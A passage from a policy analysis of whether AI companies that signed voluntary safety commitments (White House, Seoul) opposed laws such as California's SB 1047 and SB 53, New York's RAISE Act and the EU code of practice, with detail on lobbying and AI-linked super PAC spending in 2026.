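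Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, gave a more revealing reason for changing it. Gallagher reports him saying that it had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", because admitting to them would have meant a slowdown, though he did not think Anthropic had given in to this pressure. The new version also introduced a risk report every three to six months, and the Future of Life Institute's reviewers credited the company for having outsiders review these reports. METR's policy director, quoted by Zhang and colleagues, worried that without clear thresholds the danger could rise gradually, with no obvious point at which to stop.

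These amendments are hard to reconcile with the Seoul promise to stop, which made no exception for what competitors do. A company could reply that it sets its own thresholds and now defines them by the risk it adds to what already exists. The Seoul text allows that argument, but a promise that lapses once a competitor goes ahead is much weaker than the one the companies announced in 2024.

In the Future of Life Institute's latest ratings, seven reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause. They gave Anthropic a B− for its safety framework, OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, Meta a C− and xAI a D. No company's overall grade was higher than Anthropic's C+, but the overall grades measure more than promise-keeping. For example, they take into account whether a company endorsed a 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence, which none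 of the companies had promised to do.

### What would not exist without the promises

Compliance rates also depend on who signs, because they count only signatories. A company that already tests its models has little reason not to promise testing, while one that would have to hire a testing team may decline to sign.

This selection problem affects the White House results. The members of the Frontier Model Forum may have scored highest because the commitments changed their conduct, or because they were large companies with safety staff before they signed. Membership probably also raised their scores, since two of the 30 indicators measure whether a company shares information through a forum or similar mechanism. Wang and colleagues scored each company once, so their results cannot show how much any company improved.

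The Seoul promise is easier to assess because the publication dates are known. Twelve of the 20 signers (60%) have published a framework, but four of them did so before signing. Google, one of the four, published its framework only four days before the UK government announced the commitments and may have had the summit in mind. Of the 16 signers that still had to write a framework, eight (50%) did so.

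The timing suggests that the promise affected those eight. Naver published within a month of the Seoul summit. Meta, G42, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and Cohere all published between 3 and 11 February 2025, as the deadline arrived, and Nvidia followed on 17 February. The laws and codes that now call for such frameworks came later. The EU finished its code of practice in July 2025, and California passed SB 53 in September. Some of these companies might have written a framework eventually, perhaps because they expected regulation, but it is hard to explain without the promise why six of them published in the same nine days.

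The promise had the least effect beyond the usual American laboratories, where it could have added the most. *New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit*, a May 2024 post on an AI safety forum, welcomed the signatures of Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and a Chinese company because they widened the agreement beyond those laboratories, but none of the three has published a framework.

The Future of Life Institute rates two companies that did not sign at Seoul, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud, and neither has published a framework. Its reviewers gave Alibaba Cloud a D− for its framework and DeepSeek an F, the same grades they gave two signers, Z.ai and Mistral respectively. A signer that published nothing therefore did no better than a company that had never signed. The comparison is rough, because DeepSeek and Alibaba had both signed the separate Chinese commitments.

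A framework also matters only if it affects how a company builds and releases its models, and evidence of that is sparse. The clearest example is Anthropic's launch of Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Zhang and colleagues report that Anthropic applied stricter security and stronger protections against misuse as a precaution, because it could not clearly rule out that the model had reached one of the company's thresholds. But Anthropic had adopted its policy eight months before Seoul, so the episode is better evidence for the value of having a framework than for the effect of the Seoul promise. The pressure that Karnofsky described also suggests that frameworks can matter, since nobody would have been tempted to understate what a model could do if the policy required nothing.

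For the six signers that published nothing, the first premise looks sound. It is also plausible for Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Magic, which already had frameworks, though signing may have made those harder to abandon quietly. It is weakest for companies such as Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, which had no public framework before and published one on time. It is unknown whether those frameworks changed any decision about a model. Wang and colleagues suggest that companies report, perhaps six months after making a commitment, what they did only because of it. Neither the White House nor the Seoul text provides for such reports.

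## Whether companies opposed laws that would enforce the same promises

The second premise of the safety-washing charge is that the company opposed binding rules that would require what it had promised. Few laws match a promise exactly, so it matters which parts of a law the company objected to. Opposing a duty it never promised to take on, such as checking the identity of people who rent its computers, is not evidence that it opposed rules enforcing its promises.

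California's SB 1047, which state senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024, was the bill that most closely matched the companies' promises. It would have required developers of the largest AI models to test them, follow a written safety plan and hold back any model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. The legislature passed it in late August 2024, three months after the Seoul summit, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later.

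### SB 1047 beside the Seoul promise

The bill applied to models that took more than 10^26 computing operations and cost over $100 million to train. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection estimated in *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) that the computing threshold was roughly ten times the computing power used to train any model that existed in June 2024. The table compares the Seoul promise with the final bill, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024).

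| Subject | Seoul promise (May 2024) | SB 1047 as passed (August 2024) | Repeated or added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | Assess risks before release and, "as appropriate", before and during training | Assess risks before release or regular use, and keep records that would let outsiders repeat the tests | Repeated, with stricter records |
| Thresholds | Each company decides what risk is intolerable | One standard for all: an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm, such as mass casualties from a biological weapon | Added |
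| Safety plan | Publish a safety framework and follow it | Publish a safety and security protocol, with limited redactions, and follow it | Repeated |
| Holding back a model | Do not develop or deploy a model whose risks stay above the company's threshold | Do not use or release a model that poses an unreasonable risk | Repeated for release |
| Shutdown | None | Be able to halt training and every copy the developer controls | Added |
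| Outside checks | Explain how outsiders take part, "if at all" | Hire an independent auditor every year from 2026 | Added |
| Incidents | "Work toward information sharing" | Report safety incidents to the state attorney general within 72 hours | Added |
| Liability | None | The attorney general can sue for damages and court orders | Added |
| Penalties | None | Up to 10% of the cost of the computing used in training, or 30% for later violations, if a violation causes harm or an imminent threat to public safety | Added |

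The core of the bill was therefore the same as the promise. The promise was stricter on one point, because the companies had agreed not to develop an excessively dangerous model, while the bill banned only using or releasing one. The fines were modest for companies of this size. For a model that cost $100 million in computing to train, the maximum was $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a later one.

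The common standard was the most important addition. A company that kept its Seoul promise by setting a lax threshold might still have broken the California law. Courts would have had to decide what "unreasonable" meant by considering the quality of the developer's safety plan, whether the developer had followed it, and how it compared with the plans of similar developers.

The bill also covered a developer's use of a model inside the company, except for training and evaluation. *New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit* had called it regrettable that the companies promised nothing specific about such use. Other parts of the bill had little to do with the promise. They protected whistleblowers, required cloud companies to identify customers who rented enough computing power to train a covered model, and set out plans for a public computing cluster for researchers and startups.

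### The companies that opposed the bill

OpenAI, Google and Meta, which had all signed both the White House and the Seoul promises, opposed SB 1047.

In a letter to Wiener on 21 August 2024, OpenAI (2024) supported the aim of developing and deploying frontier AI safely, but argued that the federal government, rather than the states, should regulate such models. It reasoned that the models affect national security and competition with China, and that differing state laws would slow innovation. It described the existing promises as part of the federal effort. It also warned that engineers and entrepreneurs might leave California.

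Wiener replied that OpenAI "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill", according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). That was nearly true. OpenAI mentioned the provisions on chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, but it objected to state officials enforcing them and did not say that the tests were impractical or the fines too high.

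OpenAI had some grounds for preferring federal law. At Seoul the companies agreed to involve their "home governments", which the text defines as the government of the country where a company has its headquarters. For OpenAI, that was the US federal government. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had also told Congress in May 2023 that a federal agency should license the most powerful AI systems, which would have been stricter than SB 1047.

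However, OpenAI's letter said the three federal bills it endorsed would give Congress's backing to the US AI Safety Institute, widen access to research computing and promote AI education. None of these measures would make a company keep its safety promises. SB 1047 also would not have applied where federal law preempted it, so Congress could still have replaced it. The letter is therefore strong evidence for the second premise. OpenAI opposed a bill that repeated the core of its promise, and it offered no amendment that would have made the bill acceptable.

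Meta also objected to the bill's content. The Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI* quoted a letter to Wiener from Rob Sherman, a Meta privacy executive, who said the bill would create "a mandate to meet standards that don't exist". He wrote that no benchmarks existed for the safety testing the bill required, and that industry and governments were still working out which to use. Meta sent the letter in June 2024, about a month after promising in Seoul to assess its models against thresholds for severe risk.

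Meta's Seoul promise and its opposition to the bill are not quite contradictory. Under the promise, Meta had until February 2025 to publish its framework and could choose the thresholds and tests. A company may reasonably promise to develop a test while opposing a law that assumes a good one exists. But the bill also let developers design their own testing procedures, and Meta published a framework by the deadline. The lack of agreed benchmarks was a better argument against letting a court judge the tests than against requiring tests at all.

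Meta also objected to the bill because it feared being held responsible for what others did with its Llama models, whose weights anyone can download and modify. It had not promised to accept that responsibility. The Seoul promise contained nothing specific about openly released weights, while the bill covered some modified copies as well as the original model. Legislators partly addressed this concern by limiting the shutdown duty to copies a developer controls. The developer still had to take reasonable care that modified versions would not enable a catastrophe, which is much harder once anyone can download the weights.

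Google told lawmakers that the bill would make California "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions for AI development and deployment", according to a CalMatters story published by Local News Matters. This prediction about the effect on business doesn't show which duties Google would have accepted. The same story said the large companies had said little about the whistleblower protections. Opponents mostly attacked the testing requirements and other safety provisions, which overlapped most with the promises, and argued that compliance costs would hurt startups. Supporters answered that hardly any startup could afford to train a model large enough for the bill to cover.

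Microsoft, another signer of both promises, did not formally oppose the bill. One of its lobbyists told Lovely (2024, *California’s AI Safety Bill Is a Mask-Off Moment for the Industry*) that the company was neutral but preferred a national law. Some signers also belonged to trade groups that opposed the bill, which raises the question of when a group's lobbying counts as its members' own.

### Anthropic's amendments and xAI's support

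Anthropic at first refused to support SB 1047 as written. In a letter to the Assembly's appropriations committee on 23 July 2024, Anthropic (2024) called the bill's safety plans "broadly similar in spirit" to the frameworks that 16 companies had promised at Seoul. It said frontier developers should have such plans, tell the truth about them and have a reason to make them effective. It also said the private sector lacked adequate incentives to manage catastrophic risks.

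Anthropic mainly objected to what it called pre-harm enforcement. It argued that the July version of the bill would let the state sue a company for large penalties over a plan the state considered inadequate, before anyone was harmed. Anthropic proposed that the state should require companies to publish and follow a plan, but let them decide its contents. If a catastrophe then occurred and a defect in the plan had contributed to it, the company would share liability. Anthropic also wanted to drop a proposed new regulator and the checks on cloud customers, protect fewer whistleblowers, and give companies 15 days instead of 72 hours to report incidents.

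Some people who worked on AI safety saw this as an attempt to weaken the bill. A researcher at a leading company told Lovely that colleagues in safety were "annoyed with the Anthropic letter". Several of the changes would have weakened the bill. But Anthropic was offering to let the state punish it for failing to follow its own plan, which would have made much of its Seoul promise binding. It also accepted liability after a catastrophe, which it had not promised at Seoul. It most resisted letting officials decide in advance whether a plan was good enough.

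On 15 August the appropriations committee passed the bill with amendments that partly responded to Anthropic, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #40*. Legislators dropped the new regulator and made the quality of a company's plan relevant to whether it had taken reasonable care. They kept the cloud checks and the 72-hour deadline. Anthropic described the result as halfway between the original bill and its own proposal.

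On 21 August, the same day as OpenAI's letter, Anthropic (2024) told Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though it was not certain. It still worried about the rules for auditors and the attorney general's power to seek court orders before any harm occurred. It thought a company like itself could feasibly comply. It also said promises were not enough because some developers had no safety plan, others were vague about theirs, and nothing stopped a company from making misleading statements about its tests.

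Anthropic also thought national security might, in theory, belong with the federal government. But it doubted that Congress would act in time, and concluded that California could reasonably go first. The two companies had made the same promises at the White House and Seoul, but they disagreed about whether to wait for the federal government to act.

xAI had signed at Seoul but not at the White House. Elon Musk, its founder, publicly endorsed SB 1047. When the companies signed the Seoul commitments, xAI's safety adviser, Dan Hendrycks, had said in the UK government press release that they helped lay "the foundation for concrete domestic regulation". Hendrycks also founded the Center for AI Safety, whose lobbying arm co-sponsored the California bill, so xAI's closeness to the sponsors may explain some of its support.

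### Had the companies already agreed to it?

Two former OpenAI employees, Saunders and Kokotajlo (2024), answered the company's letter two days later in *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers on SB1047*. They argued that developers, including OpenAI, had "already largely agreed to" the bill's requirements at the White House and Seoul. The main difference, they wrote, was that the bill would make companies show the public that they were keeping their commitments, and hold them accountable if they did not. They thought OpenAI's opposition raised doubts about how much those commitments were worth.

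The Assembly's privacy committee had made a narrower version of this point in June, finding that the bill's risk assessments broadly matched procedures that developers "already claim to implement". Wiener wanted to turn these procedures into law because "we don't know who will run these companies in a year or five ...", as Local News Matters quoted him. A promise by today's executives offers little protection if their successors face stronger pressure for profit.

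Anthropic's July letter contains the best answer to Saunders and Kokotajlo. Promising to write and follow a safety plan is different from letting the state judge the plan, even if both concern the same tests. Anthropic said its leaders had spent months drafting its policy, yet found many ambiguities the first time they applied it to a product. If legislators or officials chose the wrong tests, companies would spend effort on methods that did not work and might be stuck with them. A company can therefore promise to test and oppose a legal standard for testing without contradicting itself.

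Early versions of the bill gave such worries some basis. One would have exempted a model if its developer certified, before training it, that it had no hazardous capabilities. The privacy committee agreed with the California Chamber of Commerce that certifying a model before training it made little sense, and removed the exemption.

But by the time OpenAI wrote, legislators had narrowed the bill considerably, and Anthropic, which had argued against rigid standards in the most detail, had come to think the bill was probably worth passing. Saunders and Kokotajlo were right about the tests, the written plan and the duty to hold back a dangerous model, but they understated what the audits, deadlines and common standard of risk would add. Most of those additions were ways to check or enforce the promise, so a company that opposed the bill because of them was still largely opposing being made to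 keep its promise.

Newsom's reason for the veto differed from the companies' main objections. He argued that a law covering only the largest models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller models might be just as dangerous. Senator Scott Wiener's office, in *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, complained that Newsom had faulted the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough. Wiener called the large laboratories' commitments "admirable" but said voluntary commitments "are not enforceable and rarely work out well for the public".

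### SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

After the veto, Newsom assembled a group of academics and industry experts to advise on AI rules, and Wiener introduced SB 53 in 2025. The state Senate passed an early version by 37 votes to 0 (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 53 (Wiener)*, 2025). SB 53 makes companies follow frameworks they write themselves. It is closer to Anthropic's proposal than SB 1047 was, and has the same 15-day reporting period.

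Anthropic (2025) endorsed California's SB 53 on 8 September, three weeks before Newsom signed it. It still preferred federal rules, but wrote that AI advances "won't wait for consensus in Washington". OpenAI did not endorse the bill. In August 2025 it had asked Newsom to treat companies as complying with state requirements if they had joined the EU's code of practice or made a safety agreement with a federal agency. This request was milder than its opposition to SB 1047, because OpenAI was proposing to meet similar duties under another scheme.

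New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act also covers the safety plans of large developers. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after negotiating changes that brought it closer to SB 53. OpenAI and Anthropic expressed support for it but still asked for a federal law.

These endorsements are evidence that the companies do not reject every law that would require what they promised. But SB 53 lacks SB 1047's ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk. A company can accept a legal duty to publish and follow its own framework without accepting the state's judgement about when it must withhold a model. Of the companies discussed here, only Anthropic and xAI had spoken in favour of a bill with such a ban.

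### The European record

OpenAI's best-known lobbying in Europe took place before it signed any of these promises. *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023), a TIME article, describes this lobbying using documents that the European Commission released under freedom of information rules. In June 2022, three OpenAI employees told Commission officials they were worried that the draft AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, would label general-purpose systems "high risk", which would bring strict duties on transparency, record-keeping and human oversight.

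That September OpenAI sent EU officials a seven-page white paper arguing that GPT-3, the forerunner of ChatGPT, was not in itself a high-risk system. The company described its own safeguards, such as telling users they were dealing with AI, and appeared to suggest that these should be enough to avoid the high-risk label. It asked legislators to drop an amendment that would have classed a system as high risk if people could mistake its output for human work. It also wanted exemptions for some uses in education and employment, such as drafting exam questions or job descriptions.

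The version of the Act that the European Parliament approved in June 2023 did not contain the amendment, and it placed lighter duties on powerful general-purpose models. It is hard to know how much OpenAI influenced this, because Google and Microsoft had also lobbied for looser duties on companies that build such models. OpenAI told TIME that it had written the paper at the request of EU policymakers and supported their goal of safe AI.

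Daniel Leufer of Access Now complained that companies boast about their safety measures but refuse when someone proposes to "set that as a regulatory floor". His complaint resembles the safety-washing charge, but the documents are weak evidence that OpenAI opposed a law enforcing its own promises. OpenAI had not yet signed the White House commitments, and the high-risk category would have imposed duties well beyond the practices it described. OpenAI accepted a separate duty to label AI-generated content and supported the lighter category, which included risk assessments. The white paper mainly shows that OpenAI privately asked for a lighter law, while by 2023 Altman was publicly calling for global regulation.

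The final AI Act is a better test, because it requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce severe risks. Developers can show that they comply by following the EU's code of practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed. Signing was a smaller concession than supporting a new law, since the Act would bind them whether or not they signed.

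Meta refused to sign, saying that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. The code also covers copyright and transparency, so the refusal does not by itself show that Meta objected to the safety duties. But Meta could have signed only the chapter on safety and security, the part closest to the Seoul promise, as xAI did.

Lobbying over the Digital Omnibus, the 2026 law that postponed the AI Act's high-risk duties, is weaker evidence of broken promises. Those duties mostly concern AI in fields such as hiring and education, about which the Seoul signers had promised nothing specific. In July 2025 the head of Mistral joined other European business leaders in asking for a two-year pause before the Act's key obligations took effect. The rules for general-purpose models were then weeks away, so the request was relevant to Mistral's Seoul promise, though the company later signed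 the code.

### Where the companies divided

The companies were divided. Three of the leading signers opposed SB 1047, one was officially neutral and two broadly supported it. Anthropic's objections weakened as legislators changed the bill. Positions also varied with the type of law. OpenAI opposed a bill that would have let a court judge its safety plan, then supported New York's narrower law. Meta is the only company in the table below that both opposed SB 1047 and rejected the European code.

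| Company | Promises signed | Law or code with overlapping content | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | White House, Seoul | SB 1047 | Opposed; wanted federal regulation |
| OpenAI | White House, Seoul | SB 53 | Asked for deemed compliance through other schemes |
| OpenAI | White House, Seoul | RAISE Act | Supported the amended version |
| OpenAI | White House, Seoul | EU code of practice | Signed |
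| Google | White House, Seoul | SB 1047 | Opposed |
| Google | White House, Seoul | EU code of practice | Signed |
| Meta | White House, Seoul | SB 1047 | Opposed; objected to testing standards and the effect on open models |
| Meta | White House, Seoul | EU code of practice | Refused |
| Microsoft | White House, Seoul | SB 1047 | Officially neutral; preferred a national law |
| Microsoft | White House, Seoul | EU code of practice | Signed |
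| Anthropic | White House, Seoul | SB 1047 | Sought amendments, then judged it probably beneficial |
| Anthropic | White House, Seoul | SB 53 | Endorsed |
| Anthropic | White House, Seoul | RAISE Act | Supported the amended version |
| Anthropic | White House, Seoul | EU code of practice | Signed |
| xAI | Seoul | SB 1047 | Supported |
| xAI | Seoul | EU code of practice | Signed the safety and security chapter only |
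| Mistral | Seoul | EU AI Act and code of practice | Sought a delay to the Act, then signed the code |

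## When lobbying by others counts as a company's own

Much of the opposition to AI rules comes from trade associations, investors and political committees, many of which never signed a safety promise. Critics often attribute this opposition to the companies that did sign. Whether that is fair depends on who paid for it, how much say the company had, and what the company did if it disagreed. For the attribution to be fair, the group must also have opposed a law requiring what the company promised.

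### Trade associations

A trade association lobbies on behalf of its members, who pay for it through dues. Membership alone is weak evidence of what a company wants, since an association takes positions on many bills and any member can lose an internal argument. For example, the head of DIGITALEUROPE reportedly had "red lines" removed from the EU's ethics guidelines, but a company's membership in the association does not show whether it asked for the deletion.

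The US Lobbying Disclosure Act provides a rough test for attributing an association's lobbying to the organisations that fund it. An association must name any organisation that contributes more than $5,000 a quarter to its lobbying and actively participates in planning, supervising or controlling that lobbying. The association can usually avoid this disclosure by listing the organisation as a member on its website. The test is still sensible because it requires influence as well as money.

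A board seat gives a member some influence over a lobby group's decisions. In 2009 the US Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, was fighting climate rules that some of its members supported. Nike resigned from the Chamber's board in protest but remained a member, while Apple left altogether. Nike no longer had a say in the Chamber's decisions, but it still supported the group and so kept some responsibility for the result. A company that keeps its board seat and says nothing has a weaker defence than either, because it knows what the group is doing and can object.

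Silence from an ordinary member is harder to interpret, and so is official neutrality, such as Microsoft's on SB 1047. A neutral company may have no strong view of a bill, or it may expect its trade associations to oppose the bill for it.

### Political groups that companies pay for

A group's lobbying is easiest to attribute to a company when the company created and funds the group. In 2025 Meta set up super PACs to influence state elections, including the American Technology Excellence Project and Mobilizing Economic Transformation Across California (META). Their campaigns are Meta's own for practical purposes. But the super PACs support candidates, who will vote on many bills, so their spending does not by itself show that Meta opposed a law requiring it to do what it had promised.

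Anthropic funded the other side, giving $20 million to Public First, a network of political groups that wants stronger AI safeguards, according to Axios' *OpenAI has good opening night in 2026 primary season* (2026). *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic gives to Public First Action, a nonprofit associated with the network, on condition that none of the money goes to elections. Yet the nonprofit also funds election work, including nearly $10 million to one of the network's super PACs in a single reporting period, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026).

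The condition keeps Anthropic's money out of campaign advertising. However, a gift that pays for a group's policy work can free other donors' money for elections, so Anthropic deserves some of the credit or blame for the network's election spending. That spending is not evidence of safety-washing, because the network campaigns for stronger rules, though Anthropic may gain commercially from the rules it prefers.

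### Leading the Future and the gifts of executives

The hardest case is Leading the Future, a super PAC network that launched in August 2025. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) explains that the network supports light regulation and a single national standard that overrides state laws. *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026) uses federal filings to identify the network's main donors. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, founders of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, gave $25 million each. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave another $25 million.

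The network said it and its affiliates raised $125 million in the second half of 2025, according to NOTUS (2026). NOTUS named the investors Joe Lonsdale and Ron Conway and the AI company Perplexity among the main donors. In its launch press release, quoted by the online magazine The Argument, the network said it represented "a coalition of leading AI companies and innovators". But Perplexity, the only AI developer NOTUS named as a main donor, signed neither the White House nor the Seoul commitments.

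Andreessen Horowitz did not sign the safety promises either, so the charge of safety-washing does not apply to the firm or its founders, however hard they fight regulation. The firm's investment in OpenAI does not make their donations OpenAI's own. A venture capital firm owns parts of many companies and may want looser rules than some of them do.

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, connects the super PAC to a company that did sign safety promises. OpenAI said his involvement had "been in a personal capacity, not on behalf of the company" (Yildirim, 2026, *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC*). In June 2026 it also published a statement that "No outside political group speaks for OpenAI" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*).

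There are two good reasons to look beyond OpenAI's statement. First, *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, helped found Leading the Future. Political strategy is Lehane's job at OpenAI, so his part in creating the group is stronger evidence of the company's involvement than a gift from Brockman's own money. Second, OpenAI published the statement more than nine months after the group launched, when the group had already spent heavily in the spring primaries and OpenAI's own employees were complaining. *How employees forced OpenAI’s president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief strategy officer gave staff a preview of a company blog post on 1 June.

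On the other hand, the group spent more than $8.1 million to defeat Alex Bores in a Democratic primary for Congress, although OpenAI had accepted New York's RAISE Act, which he co-wrote. By September 2026 OpenAI was also backing two federal bills that would require independent audits of AI companies, Yildirim reported. Brockman said he disagreed with some of the group's spending. In June he told staff that he felt "terrible" about how it reflected on the company and had no plans to give more, although the group had announced a second $25 million from the couple.

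OpenAI therefore bears some responsibility for helping to create Leading the Future and for being slow to disown it, but much less for the group's later choices. If Brockman's gift counts against OpenAI, then the $1 million that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave to Public First should count in Anthropic's favour. A group of ordinary OpenAI employees also pooled more than $200,000 for the Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC that opposes Leading the Future, but nobody treats that as OpenAI's policy.

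The largest published total does not reflect these distinctions. The Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026), a study by a campaign finance nonprofit, found that AI companies, executives and investors had given over $180 million to industry-linked super PACs and nonprofits before the midterm elections. That figure combines company money with personal gifts, and Anthropic's money with its opponents'. It measures the industry's political spending in general rather than its spending against safety laws.

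The side that wants stricter rules raised less than Leading the Future but had spent more by June, nearly $28 million compared with $22 million, according to figures from the newsletter Transformer that Fortune (2026) cited.

### How the groups fared in November 2026

AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats in the 2026 elections, according to the tracker that Sataua used. Most of the money went to primaries. In late October, Sledge calculated that only 5% of the PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races.

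The most expensive fight was over Bores, whom Public First spent about $15 million to support. He lost, which was the result Leading the Future had spent money to get. But Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) noted that the winner, Micah Lasher, had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supports a moratorium on building data centres. Bores had been polling in single digits before Leading the Future began attacking him, so its campaign may have helped him.

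The table lists eight examples of the two networks' spending on races that were competitive in November. The amounts come from Sataua and from White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, and some include primary spending.

| Race | Network | Spending | Result in November |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Carolina Senate | Leading the Future | $4.8 million for Darline Graham (Republican) | Lost |
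| Montana 1st District | Leading the Future | $590,000 for Aaron Flint (Republican) | Lost |
| North Carolina 1st District | Leading the Future | $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout (Republican) | Lost |
| Florida 25th District | Leading the Future | $260,000 for Jared Moskowitz (Democrat) | Won |
| Florida 25th District | Public First | $857,000 for Scott Singer (Republican) | Lost |
| Alabama 2nd District | Public First | $960,000 for Rhett Marques (Republican) | Lost |
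| Nebraska Senate | Public First | $274,000 for Pete Ricketts (Republican) | Won |
| Colorado 8th District | Public First | $600,000 against Gabe Evans (Republican) | Evans lost |

Leading the Future did badly in these races, and Public First did only somewhat better. The results don't show how voters feel about AI rules, because Democrats did well across the country and most of the losing candidates were Republicans. In Florida, where the networks backed opposing candidates, the Democrat backed by Leading the Future won.

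A network's overall win rate is even less informative. According to Stan, Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) describes how cryptocurrency super PACs spread small sums among candidates who are almost certain to win, which rewards loyalty and improves their win rates.

The donations are not always a reliable guide to a candidate's views either. Hashim and Irwin found that Leading the Future had spent $200,000 supporting Nathaniel Moran, a congressman who co-sponsored the AI Kill Switch Act. Someone who knew only about the spending might have assumed that Moran opposed AI regulation.

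### What the lobbying forms leave out

Spending on lobbying has also risen. OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, 23% more than in the previous quarter and 61% more than a year earlier, according to the Project On Government Oversight's investigation *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*. Meta spent $5.9 million in the same quarter, the most of any large technology company, according to Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026). That was only slightly more than the $5.8 million it spent in the third quarter of 2025, as reported in Axios' *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (2025).

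Each company reports a single total, so Meta's figure also covers subjects such as privacy, taxes and content moderation, and outsiders cannot tell how much of it concerned AI safety. The forms also omit a company's position and any amendment it wanted, so two companies seeking opposite changes to the same bill can file identical entries. Anthropic spent nearly $2 million in the second quarter of 2026 on issues that included AI safety standards, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). A company trying to block such standards could have described its work in the same words.

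Counting lobbyists has the same weakness. *Generative Influence*, a study by the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen, found that more than 3,500 people, a quarter of all federal lobbyists, had reported working on AI, data centres or autonomous vehicles. The group argues that a surge in lobbying has "effectively throttled" federal regulation of AI. Most of these lobbyists represent businesses, but not all businesses want AI companies to go unregulated. The Recording Industry Association of America, for example, whose members stand to lose from AI-generated music, paid lobbyists more than $1 million in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government.

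Super PACs must name their donors, but nonprofits such as Public First Action generally do not have to. The public knows about Anthropic's gift because the company announced it. Payments can also be hard to trace. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) summarised Sledge's finding that Leading the Future had routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, and a watchdog group's allegation that this broke federal disclosure rules.

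### Scoring companies and their trade groups separately

Climate policy researchers have dealt with the attribution problem more systematically. InfluenceMap, a London think tank, uses as its benchmark the policies that climate scientists and governments consider necessary to meet the goals of the Paris Agreement. Its analysts collect evidence of what a company has said about such policies in consultations, speeches, official filings and other records. They score each piece of evidence on a five-point scale from strong opposition to strong support, and combine the results into an organisation score between 0 and 100.

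InfluenceMap scores trade associations the same way it scores companies. Each company also receives a relationship score, which averages the scores of its associations and gives more weight to closer ties, such as a seat on the board. InfluenceMap combines the company's own score and its relationship score into a letter grade but also publishes them separately, so readers can see when a company supports climate policy in its own name while belonging to groups that oppose it.

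Nobody appears to have published comparable scores for AI companies. Issue One's *Reeling From Major Lawsuit Losses, Big Tech Injects Huge Sums* (2026) covers both companies and trade associations, but it totals their lobbying expenses ($20 million for the first quarter of 2026) rather than scoring their positions. The Future of Life Institute considers some public positions in its safety grades, but those grades are for the companies themselves.

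The method would need some changes for AI. Super PACs have donors rather than members, so researchers would have to decide how much weight to give an executive's personal gift. They would also lack an agreed benchmark, because AI researchers disagree much more about which laws are necessary than climate scientists do about the need to cut emissions. For the safety-washing charge, however, a company's own promise could serve as the benchmark. Meta promised to publish a safety framework and follow it, so researchers could score Meta, its super PACs and its trade associations on whether each supported making that a legal duty.

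## Promises used as a reason not to legislate

The third premise of the safety-washing charge is that the signer used its promise as a reason against binding rules. To meet it, a company must have suggested that legislators could do less because the promise existed. A company can oppose a bill, and even mention its promises while doing so, without making that argument. One way to check is to remove the promise from the company's statement and see whether its argument against the bill still holds.

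Two letters that OpenAI sent to California politicians a year apart are the most useful documents on how promises are used as a reason not to legislate. OpenAI opposed SB 1047 in the first letter, and in the second it asked California to accept other schemes in place of state rules.

### OpenAI's letter against SB 1047

In its letter to Senator Wiener of 21 August 2024, OpenAI mainly argued that the federal government should regulate frontier models, and it cited AI safety promises to support this. It pointed out that the Biden administration had "already signed onto several agreements" on AI safety, naming the Bletchley Declaration, the Seoul Declaration and the Hiroshima Process, in which the G7 countries had agreed on voluntary guidelines for AI developers. It then cited the White House commitments and President Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023.

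OpenAI did not write that any of these made a law unnecessary, and most of its argument does not depend on them. It argued that biological and nuclear risks are matters of national security, that federal agencies have the expertise to handle them, and that states competing for the same few experts would spread that expertise too thin. It compared AI to the telephone and the internet, which the federal government mostly regulates. It left issues such as biased hiring software, deepfakes and data centres to the states.

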